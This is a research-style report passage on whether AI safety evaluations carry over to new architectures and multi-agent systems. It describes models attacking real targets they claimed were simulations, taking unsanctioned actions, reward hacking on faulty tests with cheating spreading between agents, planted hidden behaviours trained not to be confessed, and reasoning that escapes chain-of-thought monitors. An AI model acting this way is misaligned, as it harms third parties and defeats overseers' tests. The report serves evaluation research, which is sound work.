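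The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system. The model in the incident had apparently interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing.

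Anthropic then edited the evidence the model saw and reran it from chosen points in the transcript. Clearer signs that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation was therefore a poor predictor of how it would act without that belief.

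The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, decided that it was a full replica, and stopped as soon as it realised its mistake. In most reruns, however, it kept attacking, so the original run made its behaviour look better than it usually was.

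In July 2026, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it mistook them for simulations. Anthropic now considers that conclusion too strong, because it rested only on the models' statements about their surroundings. The same caution applies whenever evaluators excuse a harmful action because the model called its surroundings a simulation. Suppose a model attacks in 80% of the cases it takes to be simulated and in none that it takes to be real. If it mistakes a quarter of real cases for simulations, it will still attack in 20% of real cases.

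UK AISI encountered a similar problem in a separate test of Mythos 5, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results, though less prominently.

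Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The rule about side effects in OpenAI's Model Spec supports this approach, as does a passage cheema quotes from Anthropic's constitution, which calls it prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real. A scorer can apply that standard to a diffusion model or a state-space model without working out whether the model believed the situation was real.

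A lower rate of bad behaviour is harder to interpret. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test. Anthropic suspects that changes in training reduced the biased reasoning, and found that more alignment training reduced it in a purpose-built test. But the newer models could also have behaved better because they recognised the evaluation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree over which explanation is right in UK AISI's case. The cause of a drop is disputed here even between models from the same line, and it would be more open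 to dispute between models with different architectures.

### Evaluations that depend on written reasoning

Much of the evidence about whether models recognise tests comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer or act. Evaluators also use it to find out whether a model caused harm on purpose or by mistake. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading it can be far more effective at finding misbehaviour than looking at actions and outputs alone.

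An evaluation that relies on the chain of thought is less sensitive on a system that reasons without writing. Suppose a scorer catches 80% of bad runs when it can read useful reasoning and 40% when it sees only actions, with no false alarms. If two systems each misbehave in 10% of runs but only one writes useful reasoning, their reported rates would be 8% and 4%. Scoring both on actions alone would make the rates more comparable, but would miss 60% of the bad runs in each.

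Models are getting better at reasoning silently. UK AISI measured this with mathematics problems, rating their difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, 凤凰网科技 reports. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. Recent models could also leave specified content out of their reasoning more reliably when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. The institute gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's findings, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

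If the cause is general ability, strong models of every architecture will lose this evidence at about the same rate, and comparisons between them may remain valid even as the evaluation becomes less informative. If the cause is architecture, the same evaluation will be more sensitive on some designs than on others. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, finds that both contribute. It used two proxies for monitorability, which were how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Reasoning without a chain of thought improved as the base model's perplexity fell (that is, as it predicted text better), and also with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase control. The researchers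 call both proxies imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the blogger draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the link with perplexity and urges all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

Looped language models help separate the effects of architecture from those of training. A looped model passes each token through the same stack of layers several times, so it can do more computation before writing anything. Ouro-2.6B, for example, has 48 layers and by default applies them four times, for an effective depth of 192. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) varied the number of loops while keeping the weights the same, so training could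 not explain any difference in the results.

In five of their eight tasks, they gave the model the correct answer disguised as the user's guess. In the other three, they supplied a condition that the model should take into account. A monitor then checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint and relied on it. With $p_1$ as the success rate with the hint and $p_0$ as the rate without it, at least a share $R = (p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ of the successes must be due to the hint. The monitorability score is

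$$\min\left(\frac{P(\text{monitor detects use of the hint} \mid \text{hint given, task passed})}{R},\ 1\right)$$

If a model succeeds 40% of the time without the hint and 80% with it, $R$ is 0.5. If a monitor detects the hint's use in 30% of the successes, the score is 0.6.

When Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang told the smaller Ouro model not to reveal the hint, raising the number of loops from four to eight lowered the score from 78% to 42% on logic, from 41% to 24% on science and from 54% to 44% on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. Changes in the models' success rates did not explain the declines. Yet looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, although the models compared also differed in training. Evaluators should therefore record the number of loops and use the same number as the product, but a looped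 design is not enough reason to discard an evaluation that relies on reading the model's reasoning.

A diffusion model's sampler can settle the end of a text before its beginning, so the model may fix its conclusion before it writes the reasoning for it. That reasoning cannot have produced the conclusion, however sensible it looks. An evaluator can check for this by logging the step at which the sampler fixed each token. The evaluator could also avoid the problem by making the model finish its reasoning before it starts the answer, but the result would then apply only to a product that generates text the same way.

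### What the remedies can establish for a new architecture

Items drawn from real use make a test harder for the model to tell apart from ordinary work. An evaluator can take a recorded conversation, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model answer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing. In the formula above, realistic items bring $q_{\text{test}}$ closer to $q_{\text{use}}$, which narrows the gap even if the model would react strongly to a test it recognised.

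Records from an old architecture have limits as tests of a new one, though. They contain only the inputs that the old product accepted, so conversations from an autoregressive chatbot have no examples of text placed after the masks that a diffusion model fills in. The earlier replies in each conversation also come from the old model, and the user might have responded differently to the new model's replies. Testing agents also requires working tools, and a simulated tool can reveal that the situation is a test. Serious opportunities for harm are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 contains one, a random sample of 100,000 conversations will include only about ten, so evaluators still need artificial items for the worst cases.

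**Changing the cues** measures how a model reacts when it recognises a test. An evaluator runs the same task with stronger and weaker signs of testing, as Anthropic did with its edited transcripts, and compares what the model does. This needs only one model and no access to its internals, so it is well suited to an architecture with few examples. It can show that certain kinds of cue change that model's behaviour on those tasks. Finding no change is convincing only if the evaluator has also shown that the edits changed how often the model suspected a test, which is harder to show for a system that writes no reasoning.

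Comparing a model's test results with its behaviour after release shows whether the tests predicted that behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has started to track the gap between evaluation and production directly. Suppose an established model makes safe decisions 80% of the time in tests and 90% in use, while a diffusion model manages 80% in tests and 70% in use. The test would have been too pessimistic about the first model and too optimistic about the second. For an evaluation to transfer between architectures, the gaps must be similar in size and direction, but they need not be zero.

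Such a comparison comes too late to inform the first decision to release a model, and both settings must be scored by the same standard. Limited use inside the developer's company can provide some evidence sooner. In a pilot with OpenAI, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company examining models during training, evaluation and internal use, and may publicly explain the limits of their access. But employees' requests differ from the public's, and evidence about one developer's models may be of little use for judging another architecture.

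Until such evidence exists, bad and good results deserve different weight. A harmful action in a realistic test shows that the new system can behave that way under at least some conditions, whether or not it thought it was being tested. If the system may have recognised the test, a clean result supports a claim about its behaviour in use only after someone has measured how recognising a test changes what it does.

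## Why parts that pass their tests alone can fail together

Most of the evidence so far concerns models tested alone. Products usually combine a model with a scaffold, tools, filters and sometimes other models. A conclusion about a product therefore also needs the fifth assumption, that what holds for the model alone holds in the assembled system. Communications engineers have long dealt with a similar problem, where two products can each pass every conformance test and still fail when connected.

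### Conforming products that never complete a job

In the invented protocol from the section on conformance testing, a server must answer "request" with "ack" or "busy". Suppose the protocol also requires a client that receives "busy" to wait and send the request again. If a client that follows this rule connects to the server that always replies "busy", the two will repeat the same exchange forever. Every message is allowed at the point where it occurs, so both products conform. But the client never receives the "ack" it needs to do its job.

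The specification never requires a server to accept a job, so no sound conformance test based on it could fail this pair of products. A tester who connected the two and checked whether a job went through would soon find the problem.

Such a check is an interoperability test. According to ETSI's *Generic approach to interoperability testing* (2010), its purpose is to establish that two or more connected systems provide the required function from end to end. Interoperability tests do not replace conformance tests, because they work only through the functions a product offers its users. According to ETSI's *Interoperability Testing*, this means testers cannot use them to cause protocol errors on purpose. Two products that work correctly may never send each other a malformed message, so a conformance tester has to send one to see how a product handles it.

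Randall (2006), in *Interoperability Testing in ETSI*, told a workshop that telecommunications standards bodies had traditionally specified only conformance tests and regarded interoperability as a purely commercial issue. Most AI safety benchmarks are still at that stage, since they test a model in isolated exchanges.

### Five causes and the usual remedies

Products that conform can fail together for several reasons. The invented protocol can illustrate five of them.

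| Cause | How it could break the invented protocol |
|---|---|
| Options | "Busy" is an optional feature. A client has no code to handle it, and meets a server that uses it. |
| Ambiguity | Clients must retry "after a short wait". One client waits a millisecond, and the server treats the flood of requests as an attack. |
| Behaviour outside the tests | A client sends a second request before it gets a reply. The specification has no rule for this, and the server crashes. |
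| Different versions | Version 2 adds the reply "later", which a version 1 client does not recognise. |
| Timing | The specification sets no deadline. The server replies after four seconds, but the client gives up after two. |

Strasser, Widl and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Towards Interoperability Testing of Smart Energy Systems* that following standards does not guarantee interoperability. European energy systems provide examples. Digital substations, which control and protect parts of the electricity grid, use the IEC 61850 standards so that devices from different manufacturers can exchange data. Ambiguity and timing remain problems, so the paper lists a uniform interpretation of the standards' configuration language and time synchronisation among the requirements for testing substations. Transmission operators merge models of their own networks into a model of the whole European grid.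 They share a standard format, but they also need version control and tests of whether each operator's software handles the format properly.

Sometimes there are too many standards. *Towards an Interoperability Roadmap for the Energy Transition* (Reif, Strasser and colleagues, 2023) mentions seven competing protocols for a single interface in flexibility trading, where customers can earn money by shifting their electricity use. In telecommunications, ETSI's *Achieving Interoperable Standards* attributes interoperability problems to loosely defined interfaces, poor maintenance and the use of standards beyond their original purpose. Using a chatbot benchmark to certify a team of agents would also stretch a standard beyond its original purpose.

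AI testers have had this kind of problem with their own procedures. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026) reports that institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model, with the same style of prompt, and got different results. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the answers and how many tokens it allowed.

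Engineers have three main remedies. The first is a profile, which narrows a standard to a fixed set of options. Mulligan's *ETSI Experiences in Testing and Interoperability* lists profiles as a way to reduce potential failures. A profile of the invented protocol could require every client to handle "busy" and to wait at least five seconds for a reply. A profile for an AI product could fix the chat template, the answer format and the token limit.

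The second is a joint test event, where companies connect their products and see what breaks. ETSI's *How to organize a Plugtest Event* explains that these events also give feedback to the standard's writers, who can then remove the ambiguity that caused a failure.

The third is to test products in pairs. Ten clients and ten servers make 100 pairs, so ETSI's method tests each new product against "qualified equipment", which has already passed rigorous tests with other products. A product that passes can become qualified equipment. This saves work but can miss failures. Suppose a client with a long timeout works with both a slow server and a fast one, while a client with a short timeout works with the fast server. All four products have passed a test with a partner, but the client with the short timeout will still fail with the slow server. Under ETSI's rules, qualified equipment also loses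 its status as soon as anyone modifies it.

Even industries that know about the problem find whole systems hard to test. Strasser, Widl and colleagues surveyed 30 test facilities for *Mapping and Evolving Interoperability Testing in European Energy Systems* (2025) and found that most testing still concerned single components and that only eight facilities used automated tools.

### What three scaffolds did to safety scores

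Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much a scaffold changes the results of standard safety tests. The study covered six models from six developers: DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. Each answered questions directly and through three scaffolds:

- *ReAct*: the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a notepad and a tool that searches the prompt.
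- *Multi-agent*: a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, which the first copy may then revise once.
- *Map-reduce*: the model splits the question into smaller ones, separate calls to the model ("workers") answer them, and a final call combines their answers.

The questions came from four sets. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The third set combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. In the fourth, which tests for sycophancy, a user describes their views and then asks for the model's opinion. Across 60,112 scored answers, the share counted as safe was 75.9% for direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce.

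Map-reduce therefore lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. The other two scaffolds changed it by less than 2 points, which Gringras had decided in advance was too small to matter.

Those averages hide much larger changes. The critic raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points but lowered GPT-5.2's BBQ score by 11.9. Some BBQ questions can be answered from the accompanying passage, while for others the right response is that the passage doesn't contain enough information. With the critic, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the first kind and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the second. The critic apparently made models less likely to name anyone, even when the passage contained the answer.

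The models differed most on the sycophancy questions. The table shows how often each model avoided the sycophantic answer. Gringras excluded Gemini because the service had supplied a different version of it for these questions.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
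| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Opus led Llama 4 by 38 points when the models answered directly, but by only about 2 when they answered through the map-reduce scaffold. Someone who tested the scaffold on Llama 4, then replaced the model with Opus and expected the same effect, would have been wrong about even its direction.

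One possible reason is that the models split the questions into smaller ones differently. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in the smaller questions for half of the items, and Llama 4 did so for a quarter. Across the five models, answers avoided sycophancy 25% of the time when the smaller questions included these details and 40% when they did not. Gringras found this pattern in a post hoc analysis, which does not prove that the repeated details caused the sycophancy.

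### How much of the change was in the measurement

Three of the four question sets are multiple-choice, and map-reduce tended to drop the answer options. When Gringras logged the calls for 150 questions, half of the questions had options when they entered the splitting step, but options appeared in none of the 150 prompts to the first worker, 3 of the 148 to the second and 5 of the 125 to the third. The workers were therefore almost always answering open questions, and the final call had to match their answers to options the workers had not seen.

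Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. The table shows how many of 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions each model answered safely.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
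| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

For four of the models, much of the apparent loss of safety came from options going missing when the question was passed on. The extra instruction may also have helped, so the recovered share does not isolate the effect of the missing options.

In a separate experiment, question format changed scores even without a scaffold that splits questions. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of safe answers was higher in open-ended form by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the open-ended score was 9.2 points lower. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic of the five in multiple-choice form, with 57% safe answers against 42% for Opus, but Opus was the least sycophantic in open-ended form, with 75% against 60%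 for GPT-5.2.

Gringras attributes these gaps to the measurement rather than to the models' underlying safety. The models were the same, but the question format and the scoring method changed together. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a judge model scored the open-ended ones. Part of the gap could therefore come from a lenient judge model. Part could also be a real difference in behaviour, since a multiple-choice question shows the model the sycophantic answer and an open-ended one does not. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

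When every worker received the whole question, the scaffold made almost no difference overall. In multiple-choice form, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without it. In open-ended form, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it. The 7.3-point loss applies to multiple-choice questions put through the original map-reduce scaffold. It is a poor predictor for a product whose users ask open questions, because those questions have no answer options for the scaffold to drop.

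But missing options cannot explain every change. The XSTest and OR-Bench prompts have no options, yet map-reduce cut GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless prompts from 57% to 37% and Llama 4's refusals of unsafe prompts from 94% to 83%. Splitting a request may hide its purpose from the workers, which would make them less likely to refuse harmless and unsafe prompts alike. If so, Llama 4's result is a real loss of safety in the assembled system, and testing the model alone would not have revealed it.

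The wording of a scaffold's internal prompts can also affect safety results. Gringras ran 300 BBQ questions through a chain of four model calls and varied only the instructions. With neutral instructions, every model's accuracy stayed within 4 points of its accuracy when answering directly. With forceful instructions to look for bias, accuracy fell in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Two products advertised as having a "four-step review" could therefore have quite different effects on safety.

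Gringras also estimated how reliable an average of the four safety scores would be. The generalisability coefficient, $G$, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a combined score separates systems more consistently. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the data are compatible with both a useless average and a good one. Gringras concludes that such an average should not be used to decide whether to release a model.

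There is reason for some caution about these figures. The February post about an earlier version of the study reported a $G$ of 0.000 and a format gap of 16.2 points on BBQ, while the October version put that gap at 4.8 points. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, although map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points when Opus was excluded. The scaffolds were also simpler than most commercial ones.

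The study did not compare architectures, but a diffusion model could make the problem worse because a scaffold can supply text on both sides of the gap the model fills. If one component drafts the beginning and end of a document and leaves the middle for LLaDA to fill, it creates the condition in which Mo and colleagues found the highest harmful-response rates.

### How cheating spreads between agents

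A scaffold of the kind Gringras tested uses copies of one model to answer one question. In larger systems, agents work side by side and read each other's results. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether this makes them cheat. It included 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it took part in. About 80% of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna.

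Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report the problem. An agent cheated if it broke the rules to make that test pass.

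Working alone, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

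That comparison alone does not prove that agents copied each other, because some problems may be easier to cheat on. In another experiment, Vaid controlled what the record contained. Adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none made all three of these models cheat far more often: gpt-5.6-luna's rate rose from 44% to 96%, gpt-4.1's from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

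The 44% starting rate shows that something besides teammates influenced the agents. The team instructions included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence and no teammates, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 with an empty team record and no such sentence. Agents apparently took the description of the system as permission to cheat.

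Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer checking the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The record still showed them a method that passed the tests. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the system accepted the cheat. Among agents who saw the warning, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% cheated when it was labelled "accepted".

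Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest work. On the first problem, 11% of the remaining agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12% cheated in that later round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

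On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Whether cheating spreads evidently depends on the task as well as the network. Every task had a faulty test that made honest success impossible, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. They show that how a model behaves alone can be a very poor predictor of how it behaves in a team, even when its weights stay the same.

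Cheating can also pass between different models, at rates that depend on the pair. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models that learned to cheat on programming tests. They then gave other models new problems, with ten of a small model's passing programs as examples. The table shows how often four of the other models produced a confirmed cheat.

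| Model given the examples | Examples from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Examples from Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The two small models cheated in different ways, and the other models copied one of these methods far more readily. An evaluator who paired Claude Opus 4.7 only with Gemma would have badly underestimated the risk of pairing it with Qwen.

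Even a test of the right pair can be too short to reveal cheating. GPT-5.5 almost never cheated when it had one attempt. With the Qwen examples, it cheated in 25% of the cases where it failed and could try again after seeing the error messages. Hu and colleagues add that a low rate can mean that a model declined to cheat, but also that it did not recognise the trick or could not carry it out.

### Where the comparison with interoperability fails

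An interoperability test succeeds when the connected products complete the job, but completing it can be the wrong result for safety. For example, if the job in the invented protocol were deleting another team's files, the server that always replied "busy" would be the safe one.

In a real example, Hu and colleagues had one model write plans and another turn them into programs. When the planner was a Qwen model that had learned to cheat, Llama-3.3-70B produced a cheating program on up to 41% of the problems. With an ordinary planner, it never did. In the cheating cases, the planner wrote a clear plan, Llama followed it, and the program passed the tests, so a tester who checked only for successful cooperation would have given the two models full marks.

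Cheating can even make an agent look like a better partner. In another experiment, a coordinating model chose which of four agents should receive each task, based partly on their past test results. Several coordinators that did not cheat themselves chose the cheating agent more often than they chose an honest version of the same model.

Safety may require some parts of a system to obstruct others. Hu and colleagues added a reviewer that could reject programs, and every reviewer they tried reduced the number of cheats that got through. But the reviewers that let almost no cheats through also rejected some honest solutions. An interoperability test would record only that fewer jobs were completed. A safety test of the whole system has to distinguish a job that the reviewer rightly stopped from one that failed for no good reason, so it needs standards for both harm and success.

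The same experiments also show that a model's bad result when tested alone does not mean that a system containing it will fail. Llama 4 became less sycophantic inside a scaffold that made Opus more sycophantic. Similarly, a model that sometimes cheats may still be acceptable in a system whose reviewer catches the cheating. By contrast, a protocol product that breaks a rule does not conform, whatever equipment it is connected to.

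ETSI's rule that modified equipment must qualify again also applies to AI systems, and when agents work as a team, the whole team should requalify. Suppose a company replaces one autoregressive model in a team with a diffusion model. The other agents read what the new model writes, so their behaviour may change even though nobody has altered them. Testing the diffusion model alone cannot detect that change.

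## How to check that an evaluation carries over to a new architecture

Each of the five assumptions behind a transfer can fail while the others hold, so an evaluator has to check each one separately. The evidence is sufficient when any failure large enough to reverse the conclusion would probably have shown up in at least one check. A low harmful-response rate when the new model takes the old benchmark is far from sufficient, because a model that is incapable or detects that it is being tested would also get a low rate. The evaluator should also decide before testing which results would count as a failure, because awkward results are easy to explain away afterwards.

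Suppose a company sells a writing assistant built on an autoregressive model. It has a benchmark of 500 harmful requests that was validated on several autoregressive models. Its current model gives harmful answers to 5% of the requests. The company wants to switch to a diffusion model and use the same benchmark to decide whether the switch is safe. The new model will answer typed requests in a chat box and also fill gaps in users' documents. All figures for this company are invented.

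### Stating the claim and listing the new inputs

"The new model is as safe as the old one" is too vague to test. A better version is that when people use the product to ask for something harmful, the diffusion model gives a harmful answer at most two percentage points more often than the old model did. This claim needs all five assumptions because it compares two architectures and concerns a finished product in real use. In their checklist in *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) also ask evaluators to write down what a benchmark is not meant to measure, which here would include over-refusal and resistance to expert attackers.

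The company then lists everything that can affect an answer, much as a supplier fills in a PIXIT for a conformance test.

| Input or setting | Old model | New model in the product | What the company tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Typed by the user | Typed by the user | The existing 500 items |
| Text after the answer | None | The rest of the user's document | New items with text on both sides of a gap |
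| Answer length | At most 1,024 tokens | A row of 256 masks | 256 masks |
| Order of writing | Left to right | Most confident tokens first | The product's order |
| Number of steps | One per token | 64 | 64, and the lowest number the company might adopt to save money |

The row for text after the answer matters most, because the user controls that text and it influences what the model writes in the gap. The company controls the last three settings, so it can fix them and limit its claim to the values it tested. If it released the model's weights, users could change those settings, and the company would have to vary them all in its tests.

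### Confirming that the model can do the tasks

The company writes harmless versions of 200 of the harmful requests, similar in length and difficulty. For example, a request for a threatening letter to a witness might become a request for a firm letter to a late-paying customer. The old model answers 97% of the harmless requests adequately. The diffusion model answers 94% adequately at the product's settings but only 60% when it writes in random order, so a low rate of harmful responses in random order would be poor evidence that the model is refusing.

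Some answers will still be incoherent. Suppose the diffusion model's 500 answers include 23 that are harmful and 40 that make no sense. Counting the nonsense as safe gives a harmful answer rate of 4.6%. Excluding it as inconclusive leaves 460 answers and a rate of 5.0%. If a better sampler would have turned all 40 into harmful answers, the rate would be 12.6%. The company should report the 40 incoherent answers separately, and having that many is a reason to improve the sampler before drawing conclusions about refusal.

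Evaluators should also reread the test prompts. Truong and Koyejo describe sets of "harmful" prompts that include harmless ones, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A new model that was better at recognising harmless requests would answer more of these and so look less safe.

### Calibrating the scorer

Next, people label answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them, and the company calculates the scorer's error rates separately for each model. In a simulation by Truong and Koyejo, the scorer wrongly flagged 5% of one model's harmless answers and 15% of another's, so the measured rates of harmful answers were 17% and 25.5% even though the two models were equally safe.

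The labellers have to read each answer to the end. In one example from Wang and colleagues' experiments with LLaDA, the model apologises, says it cannot help, and then lists steps for starting a cult. Their human raters marked an answer as unsafe if harmful instructions followed an initial refusal. On one set of attacks, the human raters and one automatic judge found slightly higher attack success rates than another judge did, but all four evaluators compared agreed that the group's defence had made the model safer. This agreement is encouraging for comparisons between two versions of one diffusion model, but it does not show that the judges would treat a diffusion model and an autoregressive one alike.

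If 5% of answers are harmful, the company's 500 items yield only about 25 harmful answers to label. The company can get more from a deliberately unsafe version of the diffusion model, which writes in much the same style. If the scorer catches 90 out of 100 harmful answers, the uncertainty in its catch rate falls to about six percentage points either way.

### How to make a positive control

That deliberately unsafe version is a positive control, a model known to have the behaviour the evaluation is meant to detect. If the evaluation gives it a good score, a good score for the real model is weak evidence that the real model lacks the behaviour. Researchers often call such models "model organisms", after the animals biologists breed for experiments. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists them among its examples of evaluation methods.

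The easiest method is to tell a model to misbehave and check whether the evaluation detects it. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that generates scenarios that might bring out a behaviour the researcher chooses, then measures how often and how severely it occurs. To validate the tool, Anthropic used system prompts to give models ten quirks and compared them with ordinary Claude models. Bloom distinguished the two in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, a manual review found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the one with the quirk, so the problem was with the control. Evaluators therefore need to measure a control's behaviour independently before using it. A system prompt may also fail to produce the quirk in an early diffusion model that follows instructions poorly.

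Training plants a behaviour more firmly. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, started from Llama 3.3 70B, an autoregressive model, and chose 14 behaviours. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, for instance, and another presents code written to fit particular test cases as a complete solution. They planted each behaviour in two ways:

- *Demonstrations*: they trained the model on 6,000 conversations, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary.
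- *Documents*: they trained it on 40,000 invented documents that describe tests in which the model showed the behaviour.

The resulting models often admitted the behaviour when asked, which would make them unrealistically easy to catch. The group therefore trained each one further not to confess. One method taught the model to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the other also penalised confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 models. The group tested every model on 50 scenarios designed to elicit its behaviour, and all 56 showed the behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

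The company needs controls built from its own diffusion model, because a planted Llama could only show that the benchmark detects unsafe behaviour in Llama, which the company already has reason to believe. One control may already exist, because the version from before safety training usually complies with most harmful requests, as LLaDA's did. For controls with less unsafe behaviour, the company trains copies to comply with 10% and 30% of harmful requests. It also gives one copy the same amount of extra training on harmless conversations, to check that extra training alone does not change the score. Then it builds a matching set from the old autoregressive model.

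People read each control's answers to a separate set of realistic requests to establish its true rate. The company then runs the benchmark on all of them:

| True harmful-response rate | Score on autoregressive controls | Score on diffusion controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 6% |
| 30% | 27% | 17% |

The benchmark detects unsafe behaviour in both architectures and ranks the controls correctly, but it is much less sensitive on the diffusion model. A score of 5% would correspond to a true rate of about 5.6% for the old model and almost 9% for the new one. In this case, the labelled answers show why. The scorer stops checking for harm once it finds an apology, and the diffusion model often apologises and then complies. After the company corrects the scorer, the diffusion controls also score 9% and 27%.

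As a further control, the company trains a copy that refuses typed requests but complies when harmful text surrounds a gap. The benchmark should fail to detect this flaw. The copy gets an excellent score on the 500 typed items, which shows that those items can't support any claim about gap-filling.

### What published studies found about detection

The results from *AuditBench* suggest that relying on one kind of control is risky. An AI agent questioned each model without knowing what the researchers had planted, then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best of the extra tools, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

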